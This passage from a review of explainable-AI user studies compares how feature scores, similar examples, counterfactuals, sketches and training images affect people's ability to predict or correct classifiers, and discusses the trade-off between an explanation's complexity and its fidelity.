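The first factor is small when the linear model gives the two houses similar scores, and the second is small when their features are close overall. The program shows the training houses with the smallest b, five with the predicted label and five with the other label.

The researchers showed people houses with five features, such as living area and year of construction, and a model's prediction of whether each house had a high or low value. Participants then had to predict the model's answer for another, similar house. The table shows the results for the 86 people who passed attention checks. The test scores appear to be out of 10, and the ratings of how well people understood the prediction are out of 5:

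| Explanation | Test score | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.40 | 3.66 |
| Feature scores | 7.20 | 3.92 |
| Examples | 8.83 | 4.07 |
| Both | 8.56 | 4.13 |

People did significantly worse with feature scores than with no explanation, although they felt they understood the model better. The other three test scores did not differ significantly. Even without an explanation, people could do well by assuming that two similar houses would get the same label, so examples could improve their scores only a little.

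In *CoAX*, by contrast, people predicted a model's labels better with feature scores than without. One difference is that participants in *CoAX* saw the scores for the case they had to predict, while those in *LEAFAGE* had to apply the scores for one house to another. Another is that the *LEAFAGE* scores had no signs, and participants there found it hard to tell what value of a feature would change the prediction.

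*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding.

### Examples that show past mistakes

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people use feature scores and examples when making their own decisions. Thirteen participants used a table of personal details to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Another thirteen read short biographies and guessed each person's profession from a list of five. Everyone first decided 16 cases without the AI, then decided the same cases again with an AI prediction while thinking aloud. Each prediction came with LIME scores in half the cases and with two similar training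 examples in the other half. The AI was right in ten of the 16 cases.

| Support | Accuracy on income | Accuracy on professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI prediction and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI prediction and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than they did alone and better than the AI, which was right on 62.5% of the cases. With feature scores, they tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. The study did not test showing the AI's prediction without an explanation, so part of the gain from examples may come from the prediction itself or from seeing each case a second time. The sample was small, and the improvement over working alone was statistically clear only for professions.

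Seven of the 11 people who said they preferred feature scores did better with examples. They found feature scores quick to use, and some liked how highlighted words guided their attention through a biography. Others said the highlights made them think less about the rest of the text.

The examples had an advantage partly because each one showed both the AI's prediction and the correct answer, so people could see whether the AI had made mistakes on similar cases. In 23 of the 78 trials where the AI was wrong about the case, it was also wrong about both examples, but this happened in none of the trials where it was right about the case. People reached the correct answer in 20 of those 23 trials, but in only 9 of the 33 trials where the AI was wrong about the case and right about both examples.

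Chen and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples. That experiment showed only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so people saw no past mistakes that could have made them more cautious.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some decided alone, some saw only an AI prediction, and others saw a prediction with examples, feature scores, rules or counterfactuals. Feature scores did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of AI support. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although participants found them less understandable. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also made people more likely to follow its prediction and reduced their mental effort.

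### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people made the right decision in a classification task. People who had an AI prediction with an explanation did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people with only the prediction by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.09 means the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people with only the prediction.

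Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with the lowest risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

Haag also compared three types of explanation, measuring each against the AI prediction alone:

| Explanation | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
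|---|---|---|
| Feature scores and saliency maps | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between explanation types were not significant (p = 0.49), but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so some types may still be better than others. Averages can also hide differences between tasks, and Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. It is hard to tell from the type alone whether it does, because "examples" includes both neighbours with known mistakes and neighbours that all support the AI's label.

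Haag excluded forward simulation studies and studies in which the same people worked under several conditions. The average therefore does not directly measure user fidelity, and it leaves out the barn experiment, both studies by Folke and colleagues, *LEAFAGE*, and Chen and colleagues' study.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about pictures comes from the share of cases in which the classifier is wrong. The next table applies the break-even calculation from the barn experiment to other results. It shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, and the conditions under which the explanation would improve their total score:

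| Explanation and pictures | AI right | AI wrong | Improves the total if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and examples, barn experiment | −6.4 | +11.4 | less than 64% of the time |
| Maps, with natural adversarial images | −2.6 | +19.7 | less than 88% of the time |
| Examples, with natural adversarial images | −8.9 | +7.2 | less than 45% of the time |
| Grad-CAM, judging ImageNet labels | +3.5 | −1.4 | more than 29% of the time |
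| Neighbours, judging ImageNet labels | +3.7 | +2.5 | any share of the time |
| Neighbours, judging dog breeds | +4.4 | −8.7 | more than 66% of the time |

The thresholds are rough, and none of the researchers calculated them. The figures for Nguyen and colleagues' experiment leave out the altered pictures and use the confidence score alone as the comparison. They also give easy and hard pictures equal weight, unlike a real collection.

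In the two forward simulation experiments, explanations made people more sceptical of the classifier. When people judged labels instead, Grad-CAM and neighbours generally made them more willing to accept the classifier's labels. The difference in task may explain these results. People who have to predict a label start by expecting the true one, and an explanation can give them a reason to expect something else. If they already see the label, they may take a map or a similar image as evidence for it. Neighbours on ImageNet are the only entry in the table that improved accuracy both when the classifier's label was right and when it was wrong.

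The task may also explain why maps did better than examples for natural adversarial images, while neighbours did better than maps for judging labels. A map shows that the network is responding to something odd, which helps people predict a strange answer. To check that answer, people can use neighbours to compare the picture with the class the network named. But the experiments also used different maps and different rules for choosing examples, and Nguyen and colleagues showed everyone typical images of the class. None of the experiments varied the task while keeping the explanations the same, so this account remains a guess.

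The role of familiarity is less clear. Familiarity changed the effects of both media in the barn experiment. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. With neighbours, participants were right 76.5% of the time on ImageNet classes they knew and 74.3% on those they did not. On dogs, they were right 56.4% of the time for breeds they knew and 57.8% for the others. People who know a breed may still be unable to tell it from a similar one, so a yes-or-no question may not measure the familiarity that matters.

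Researchers also disagree on whether examples protect people from an AI's mistakes. Examples did so in Chen and colleagues' study, where people could see the AI's errors on similar cases. But Cau and Spano describe an earlier stock-trading experiment, by Cau and other colleagues, in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when given examples than when given feature scores or rules.

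## The trade-off between ease of processing and fidelity

An explanation can fail because it describes the classifier badly or because people can't understand it. Ease of processing is how little effort people need to interpret an explanation correctly. Yang and colleagues divide it into two parts: how well the explanation's form suits human perception and thinking, and how complex the explanation is. Designers can often improve the form without losing information, but reducing complexity usually means leaving out some of what the classifier does.

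### Better forms for the same information

Suppose a bank's classifier flags risky loan applicants. Ten per cent of applicants fail to repay, and the classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Few people can use these conditional probabilities to work out how likely a flagged applicant is to fail to repay.

Natural frequencies make the same problem easier. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 fail to repay, and the classifier flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who repay. So 80 of the 170 flagged applicants, or 47%, fail to repay. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret natural frequencies more accurately than conditional probabilities, especially when they see the frequencies as a grid of small icons.

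Layout also affects how easy an explanation is to follow. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran their experiments on rules with each rule on its own line, the conditions in blue and the outcomes in orange. People in pilot tests seemed to find this easier to follow than paragraphs.

A different notation can make an explanation smaller without changing its content. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that separate branches can merge again. To express a rule that approves a loan if an odd number of ten conditions hold, a tree needs 1,024 leaves. A diagram needs only 19 tests, because after each condition the branches merge into two, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count.

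### Loss plus a penalty for size

Once the form is fixed, a smaller explanation usually agrees less with the target model. Designers commonly balance the two by minimising

loss + λ × size

The number λ sets how heavily size counts. In the methods that Vidal and Ferry survey, size can be, for example, the number of features in a scoring system or the number of conditions in a list of rules. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) state the goal for mimic models the same way, and note that more faithful mimics are often larger and harder to read.

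This objective follows from the Bayesian Teaching formula under two assumptions. Let the target inference Θ be the target model's labels on n inputs, and let the explanation x be a mimic tree with s leaves that gets k of these labels wrong. The first assumption concerns the learner model: it expects each of the tree's labels to be wrong with a small probability ε, independently of the others. Then

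P_L(Θ|x) = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ εᵏ

The other assumption is that the prior P(x) shrinks by the same factor with every extra leaf, so that it is proportional to e^(−γs). The best tree maximises P_L(Θ|x) P(x), which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm:

k log((1 − ε)/ε) + γs + constant

Dropping the constant and dividing by n log((1 − ε)/ε) doesn't change which tree is best, and leaves

k/n + λs, where λ = γ / [n log((1 − ε)/ε)]

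The loss k/n is the share of inputs on which the tree and the target model disagree. With 1,000 inputs and λ = 0.001, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it removes more than one disagreement. Other priors give other penalties, such as LIME's limit of K weights, which corresponds to a prior under which all models within the limit are equally likely and all others have zero probability.

Here are the totals for three invented trees:

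| Leaves | Disagreement with the target model | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.240 | 0.204 |
| 16 | 10% | 0.260 | 0.116 |
| 256 | 6% | 2.620 | 0.316 |

The smallest tree is best with λ = 0.01 and the middle one with λ = 0.001. The largest tree is best only if λ is below about 0.00017, because its 240 extra leaves reduce disagreement by just four percentage points. The right λ depends on how much effort an extra leaf adds for the people reading the tree.

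### Faithful explanations that people misapply

Setting λ to zero would favour the most faithful mimic, but people might then predict the target model less accurately. With two labels and independent errors, a mimic that agrees with the target model on a share f of inputs, and that people apply correctly on a share a, gives a user fidelity of

f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

A large tree that is 95% faithful but that people apply correctly only 70% of the time gives a user fidelity of 68%. A small tree that is 85% faithful and that people apply correctly 95% of the time gives 81.5%. To match the small tree, people would have to apply the large one correctly 85% of the time.

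The small tree gives higher user fidelity even if the errors are not independent. User fidelity is highest when people's mistakes coincide with the mimic's as often as possible, because the two then cancel out. In that case it reaches 75% for the large tree, but for the small tree it is at least 80% however the errors overlap.

The size penalty is therefore a rough proxy for how often people will misapply an explanation. It works only if people make more mistakes with larger explanations.

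### The cost of extra lines and new concepts

Two experiments measured this effect with decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed people rules that supposedly described what an alien likes to eat or which medicines it needs. Using aliens prevented people from relying on prior knowledge. Participants read observations about the alien and a recommendation, then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed responses from the 452 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over an answer.

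The researchers varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of new concepts from 1 to 5. A new concept is a defined term that other rules use. For example, one line might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and a later line might recommend fruit and grains if "windy" is true and it is the weekend. In some versions, they left the concept unnamed and wrote out its definition wherever it applied.

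Lage and colleagues repeated the experiment with 900 new recruits, of whom they analysed 367. They added two tasks: choosing a recommendation from the rules, and judging whether a changed observation would alter the answer. The table shows how many seconds each change added to correct responses:

| Change | Meals, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Meals, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
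| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Leaving concepts unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

In the 2019 experiment, participants took about six times as long to process a new concept as an extra line. Extra lines had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. A penalty that counts only lines would therefore miss the kind of complexity that slows people most. By these estimates, introducing two new concepts to save six lines makes the rules about six seconds slower to use.

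Part of this gap comes from the design, because participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. The processing burden of a line also fell by about two thirds between the two experiments, so a λ that suits one task and layout may not suit another.

Contrary to what Lage and colleagues had expected, naming a concept slowed people down. The named and unnamed versions expressed the same rules, so they differed in form but not in information. The researchers suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

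Greater complexity had no significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiment. In 2018, accuracy tended to fall with more lines and rise with more new concepts, but few of these trends were significant. The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which in 2019 ruled out more than half of the recruits. People with less ability or less time might make more mistakes instead.

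Yang and colleagues object that these results are hard to interpret because the experiment ignored the possible benefits of complexity. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, so there was no target model that a longer set of rules could have described more faithfully. The results show how many more seconds people need to process a more complex explanation, but they can't show when the complexity is worth the extra time.

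### More coefficients, fewer corrected errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied complexity without varying model fidelity. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. There was no mimic. Some participants saw the model itself, which in its simpler version was

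price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another model used eight features, including these two. Other participants saw one of the two models as a black box, with its inputs and prediction but no coefficients. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for all but one unusual apartment.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, and about a fifth of them saw no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, worse even than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had the same result.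 A complete and faithful description of a model can therefore be less useful for predicting its output than no description.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model. The model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't, whether the model had two features or eight.

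The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. A fourth experiment, with 800 participants, tested the idea more directly. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those given the black box, but the difference was not significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

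This suggests that warning people about unusual cases, or hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them, could help without simplifying the model. But the researchers tested only laypeople with one kind of model, and results for predicting prices may not apply to predicting labels.

### Sketches instead of heatmaps

Because heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it means, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, replace them with line drawings. For a classifier of facial expressions, the program works as follows:

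1. The classifier predicts which facial movements are present, such as raised inner eyebrows, and uses them to predict the expression.
2. Grad-CAM marks where the evidence for each movement lies.
3. Another network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the program favours the lines in the marked areas.
4. The program places 24 curved strokes on these lines and adjusts them in 1,000 steps, which takes about ten seconds.

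The adjustments minimise

L = −cos(z_s, z_x) − 0.1 cos(z_s, z_y) + 0.01 κ

Here z_s, z_x and z_y are lists of features for the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label. CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in the same way, produces them. The last term, κ, measures how sharply the strokes bend, so the formula is again a loss plus a penalty for complexity.

Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly people could read the sketches by showing 176 participants 72 displays each, some for only a thirtieth of a second. Participants then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. At the shortest duration, they matched the classifier's label more often with a sketch or a simple outline than with the photograph, and they did worst with heatmaps. At longer durations, they identified more facial movements from sketches than from any other display except the full photograph.

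These heatmaps were unusually hard to read because they had no photograph underneath. A version that showed the photograph only in the important areas was easier to interpret, but people still identified fewer movements with it than with sketches.

The experiment also didn't test whether participants understood the classifier, because they named the expression they saw and did no forward simulation. The program adjusts each sketch towards the predicted label, so a sketch could look convincingly happy even if the classifier had relied on something irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketches as rationalisations that go beyond the classifier's own computation, and they didn't measure whether sketches help people find its errors. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns against confusing readability, plausibility and faithfulness, and the speed test is evidence that the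 sketches are readable but not that they are faithful.

In a smaller study, ten people without clinical training looked at photographs of skin lesions with different overlays. Some found that the sketch's broken lines helped them judge whether a lesion's border was irregular, a detail that a blurred heatmap hid. One said that the sketch, which was more complex than a plain outline, took longer to understand.

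### Why a single scale can't rank the media

It is tempting to rank explanation media from easy but vague to difficult but faithful. Each medium, however, is easy in some respects and hard in others:

| Medium | Fit with perception | What adds complexity | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Very good, since people recognise them at a glance | More images | Why the method chose them |
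| Regions | Good if people can name the part | More regions | What the network takes the part for |
| Saliency maps | Good for location, poor for meaning | Scattered bright areas | How the evidence leads to the label |
| Feature scores | Good if signed and few | More columns | What happens if a value changes |
| Trees and rules | Moderate, since people must read them step by step | More leaves, lines or new concepts | Whether the target model uses the same reasons |

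Training images show most clearly why one scale isn't enough, because a larger explanation can take less effort to understand. Two photographs of flagpoles against a blue sky are easy for anyone to recognise, but they don't show whether the model relied on the pole or the sky. Adding a photograph of a flagpole against a grey sky gives people more to look at but makes the right conclusion easier to reach.

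More detail can also help in other media. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, and one in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people understand it accurately. In the *CoAX* simulations, accuracy also rose with the number of signed scores.

Model fidelity is also hard to compare across media. A program can measure a decision tree's fidelity by counting how often its labels match the target model's, but a photograph's fidelity depends on what a viewer concludes from it about other inputs. Bayesian Teaching makes the comparison possible by scoring every medium against the same target inference, but the accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the learner model represents the viewer's reasoning.

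### How much complexity experts can handle

According to Yang and colleagues, the right amount of complexity depends on the target inference and on the capacity of the explanation's users. Experts tolerate more complexity in their own field, possibly because they have learned to group details into larger units. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for someone who already knows these names.

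This may explain why new concepts took so much effort in the experiments with aliens. Participants had to learn a definition, such as the one for "windy", and apply it immediately. A doctor already knows the term "sepsis", so using it in a rule could shorten the explanation without adding much effort. Neither experiment tested this, because both deliberately used concepts that were unfamiliar to all participants.

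Expertise in one field doesn't help people understand every kind of explanation. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, note that data engineers read feature-importance plots easily but often lack the knowledge to judge what they mean for a decision. Doctors and energy traders tend to have that knowledge but find the plots harder to read. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend using separate learner models for groups such as engineers and clinicians, and testing an explanation's complexity on its intended users. By the same reasoning, a value of λ that suits one group may be wrong for another.

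### When an explanation only feels easy

Asking people which explanation they find easiest takes less work than testing what they can do with each one, but the results can differ. In Chen and colleagues' study, most participants who preferred feature scores made better decisions with examples.

People's confidence in a model can also be misleading. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Yet they followed the predictions no more closely when estimating prices. The difference in confidence was small and wasn't significant in the second experiment.

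In Lage and colleagues' experiment, difficulty ratings largely followed response time. Each new concept made people rate the task about 0.2 points harder on a five-point scale but did not significantly affect their accuracy. The researchers note that participants on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour if they finish sooner, which could explain why they disliked slow explanations. A designer who sets λ from such ratings may remove details that people could have used correctly with a little more time.

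## Why curated training data is a natural medium, and where it fails

Yang and colleagues suggest that designers can often find an easily processed medium in the model's own training data, because such data are typically "curated by and hence understandable to humans". Their framework paper makes this argument in a single sentence. A fuller version has four premises:

1. People collected and labelled the data, so people can understand it.
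2. People can learn a category from a few examples, so they don't need to see the whole dataset.
3. The model learned its behaviour from the same data, so the data can show what it learned.
4. Designers can cut the data into regions or pixels when whole examples are too coarse.

The first and last premises come from the framework paper. The second comes from the barn experiment, whose designers cited research on how people infer principles from a few examples. The third comes from Bacha and George, who argue that a network learns the features it uses on new pictures entirely from its training set. If most cows in that set stand in grassy fields, the network may mislabel a cow in a desert as a camel.

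The third premise holds only if "the same data" includes everything the network learned from. Bacha and George took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it briefly on a smaller dataset, Pascal VOC. Someone who saw only the Pascal VOC photographs would not see the images from which the network learned many of its features.

The fourth premise suits tables better than photographs, because a column keeps its meaning on its own and a pixel doesn't.

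### Two meanings of "curated"

Curating can mean building a dataset, which for ImageNet involved gathering photographs and giving each a label from a fixed list. It can also mean choosing examples from that dataset, as a designer does when picking four of the photographs to explain one prediction.

The argument depends on both kinds of curation. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, and looking at one per second without a break would take about 15 days. People will therefore see only a small sample, and assembling the dataset carefully doesn't make a sample informative. All the examples in the barn experiment came from ImageNet, yet their effect depended on which ones people saw.

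Well-chosen training instances also fail as explanations if people cannot read them. For example, a program could find the four most influential recordings in a set of raw vibration measurements, but four long lists of numbers would explain little to most people.

The two kinds of curation can conflict. People who assemble a dataset usually try to remove mislabelled and odd pictures, but the ones they miss may be those needed to explain an error.

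### What people learn from a few examples

*One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022) reports that people can learn a new visual concept from a single example. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes two further tests in which people did remarkably well after one or a few examples. One used hand-drawn characters, and the other used unfamiliar three-dimensional objects, some blurred, rotated or missing pixels.

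Medical images are much harder. According to *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, untrained people needed about 600 practice cases before they could recognise even obvious abnormalities better than chance. Novices in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* learned better when they could review each mammogram with feedback and extra diagnostic information.

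Prior knowledge may explain the difference. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* (Rule and Riesenhuber, 2021) studied a computer model of human vision. The model learned new concepts from as few as two positive examples when it could build on concepts it already had, but needed many more when it could reuse only simpler visual features. If people learn similarly, two photographs may be enough to teach a breed of terrier to someone who knows what dogs look like, but two X-rays may not be enough to teach someone who has never read one to recognize a collapsed lung.

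Curated training data may not be understandable to the person who needs the explanation. Radiologists who label X-rays produce data that radiologists can understand, but the explanation may be for a patient.

Even for people who can learn from examples, the most typical sample may not be the best one. *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval* (Giguère and Love, 2013) found that people classified new cases better after training on an idealised set than on one that matched the real distribution. Giguère and Love attribute this to people recalling only some of what they have seen. Suppose ten loan applicants look much alike, and two failed to repay. A machine that considers all ten will predict "repays" for every similar applicant and be right 80% of the time. A person who recalls one of the ten at random and predicts the same outcome will be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2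 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If the training set leaves out the two exceptions, the person will always predict "repays" and also be right 80% of the time.

Kopeć, Love and their colleagues later computed idealised training sets from a model of the learner instead of relying on rules of thumb. The best sets came from a model in which people retrieve only a few earlier examples. Memory models of this kind also work for natural objects. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, such a model predicted how accurately people would learn to sort rocks and which types they would confuse.

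In all these experiments, people learned the true categories, but an explanation has to help them predict what the classifier will do, including its mistakes. Idealised sets play down ambiguous cases, where a classifier's mistakes may be concentrated. A viewer can learn to tell barns from flagpoles from four clear photographs, but the same photographs may make the viewer more certain that the network will correctly label a barn with a weathervane.

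### Natural photographs and synthetic images

Feature visualisation generates a picture, rather than choosing photographs, to show what a part of a network responds to. It usually starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step until one unit responds as strongly as possible. In principle, the result isolates what the unit detects. Photographs can't always do this because, for example, a dog's eyes almost always appear with the rest of its face.

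*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) compares how well natural and synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit in a convolutional network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with natural images, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to the 50% chance level with no example images. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 people gave a similar result, 91% against 72%. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than laypeople.

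The natural images came from ImageNet's validation set, not its training set, so the result supports using photographs in general rather than training data in particular. A program chose them by how strongly they activated the unit, so they were also curated in the second sense. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that natural examples might have an unfair advantage when the test pictures are also natural, but reply that explanations are mainly meant for a network's behaviour on natural inputs.

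*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on nine networks. Natural images again did better than synthetic ones for every network, with scores of about 80%. But the test used photographs that produced the most extreme responses. When two of the networks were tested with photographs that produced slightly less extreme responses, scores fell sharply with natural images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. The photographs that produce a unit's most extreme responses evidently reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

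Some of these scores also reflect guessing by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, probably because the weakly activating examples showed them what the unit ignores. But elimination can't explain the whole advantage of natural images. When Borowski and colleagues showed just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, natural images still led by 73% to 64%.

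Synthetic images have improved since then. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until it activates the network's layers in a pattern similar to that of real photographs. CLIP, a separate network, recognised the intended class in 67% of the VITAL images made for ResNet-50, compared with 69% of real photographs and 13% of images from MACO, an earlier method. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also did better than those of other synthetic methods. However, VITAL still needs real photographs as a reference, and it is unclear whether people would learn more from its images than from the photographs themselves.

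### Recognising an example without knowing why it matters

Someone may recognise everything in a photograph and still not know what the network responded to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this by covering part of a photograph with a square. Participants saw two copies with the square in different places and chose the one they thought would activate a unit more strongly. To answer correctly, they had to know which part of the picture mattered to the unit.

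People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time. Nine photographs from the training set raised this to only about 67%, and synthetic images did no better. Blurring everything in the example photographs except the most important patch didn't help further, so people may need more than a marked region to work out what the examples have in common.

People may not notice that they have misunderstood an explanation. Colin and colleagues showed people nine photographs with heatmaps and a synthetic image for each feature of a network, then asked them to describe the feature. People were most confident about the features of the network DINOv2, but their descriptions agreed with one another less than their descriptions for any of the other five networks.

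### Patterns that people can't see

A network may also rely on features that people cannot perceive. Borowski and colleagues point to adversarial examples as a sign of this. These are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that still make a network give the wrong label.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that patterns people cannot see can be useful features of the data rather than faults in the network. They altered photographs imperceptibly and gave them labels that matched the alterations but looked wrong to people. A network trained on these photographs still classified ordinary ones well above chance.

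This objection challenges the first premise. People can name the object in a photograph and agree with its label without being able to see everything in the pixels that helps predict that label. The objection does not affect the third premise, because the network did learn the patterns from its training data.

Other media have the same problem. A heatmap can mark where an invisible pattern lies, but the viewer will see nothing unusual there. Some of what a network responds to must be visible, though, because otherwise people could not have used natural examples to predict a unit's strongest responses as accurately as they did. Their accuracy dropped sharply for less extreme photographs, perhaps because the patterns were subtler or because nine examples are too few.

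### Data that nobody has looked through

Developers now train many networks on pictures gathered from the web. Some of Zimmermann and colleagues' nine networks learned from 400 million pictures in LAION, a collection of web images and their captions. Looking at each picture for one second would take nearly 13 years, so no small team could check them all by eye. The people who wrote the captions also weren't sorting pictures into categories for a classifier.

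People can still easily recognise a barn in a photograph from the web, whether or not anyone has curated the collection, so the "hence" in Yang and colleagues' sentence is too strong. Labelling is worse without curation, since a caption may not include the information a classifier needs. Selection also matters more, because a random sample is more likely to contain duplicates, advertisements or pictures with misleading captions.

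There is little direct evidence on how well scraped data work as explanations. Zimmermann and colleagues found little difference between networks trained on ImageNet and versions trained on LAION, but all their test photographs came from ImageNet. Colin and colleagues compared four recent general-purpose networks with a network of the same size trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. People scored 86 when pointing to where a feature of the ImageNet network would appear in a new photograph, against 71 to 80 for the other networks, with chance at 50. The networks also differ in how they were trained, so the gap may have nothing to do with curation.

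### Similar cases that persuade without informing

Whoever chooses the examples can also choose misleading ones. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) describes an experiment with a deliberately unfair model. The model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States, and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone would pass.

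The 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass. One group saw only basic information about the model and the candidate's profile. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates from the training data. All the information shown was correct, but none of the additions revealed the model's rule.

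| Measure | First two groups | Group with all the material |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (scale score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |

The group with all the material also trusted the model more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the other groups, and nobody worked out the full rule.

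The researchers had deliberately chosen misleading examples of similar candidates. A program selected the people closest to the candidate overall, although the model used only race and gender. Their profiles showed whether they had actually passed, not what the model predicted for them. This helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail, since only a fraction of the Black men in the data had actually failed.

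The same group saw the histograms and the profiles, so the experiment can't show how much the profiles contributed. It also doesn't show that similar cases generally mislead people. In Chen and colleagues' study, examples that displayed both the AI's prediction and the correct answer helped people notice the AI's mistakes. A better explanation of the bar exam model might show its predictions for two men with the same grades, one Black and one white. Bayesian Teaching would favour such a pair if the target inference were the model's rule, but not if it were only the prediction for one candidate.

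### When nobody may show the data

Sometimes a designer has good examples but can't show them. Displaying a training example reveals that it was in the training set. If a hospital shows a patient's scan, it may reveal that the patient was treated there for a particular disease. Removing names doesn't always help, because an unusual combination of age, job and income can identify a loan applicant. A company may have a licence to train on photographs but not to publish them, and outside auditors may have no access to the data.

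One remedy is to restrict the audience, for example to doctors who are already allowed to see the scans. Another is to use similar pictures from a public collection, or from people who have agreed to this use. Borowski and colleagues' validation images show that pictures from outside the training set can explain what a unit responds to. But such pictures can't show which examples the network learned from, so they can't help trace an error to its source.

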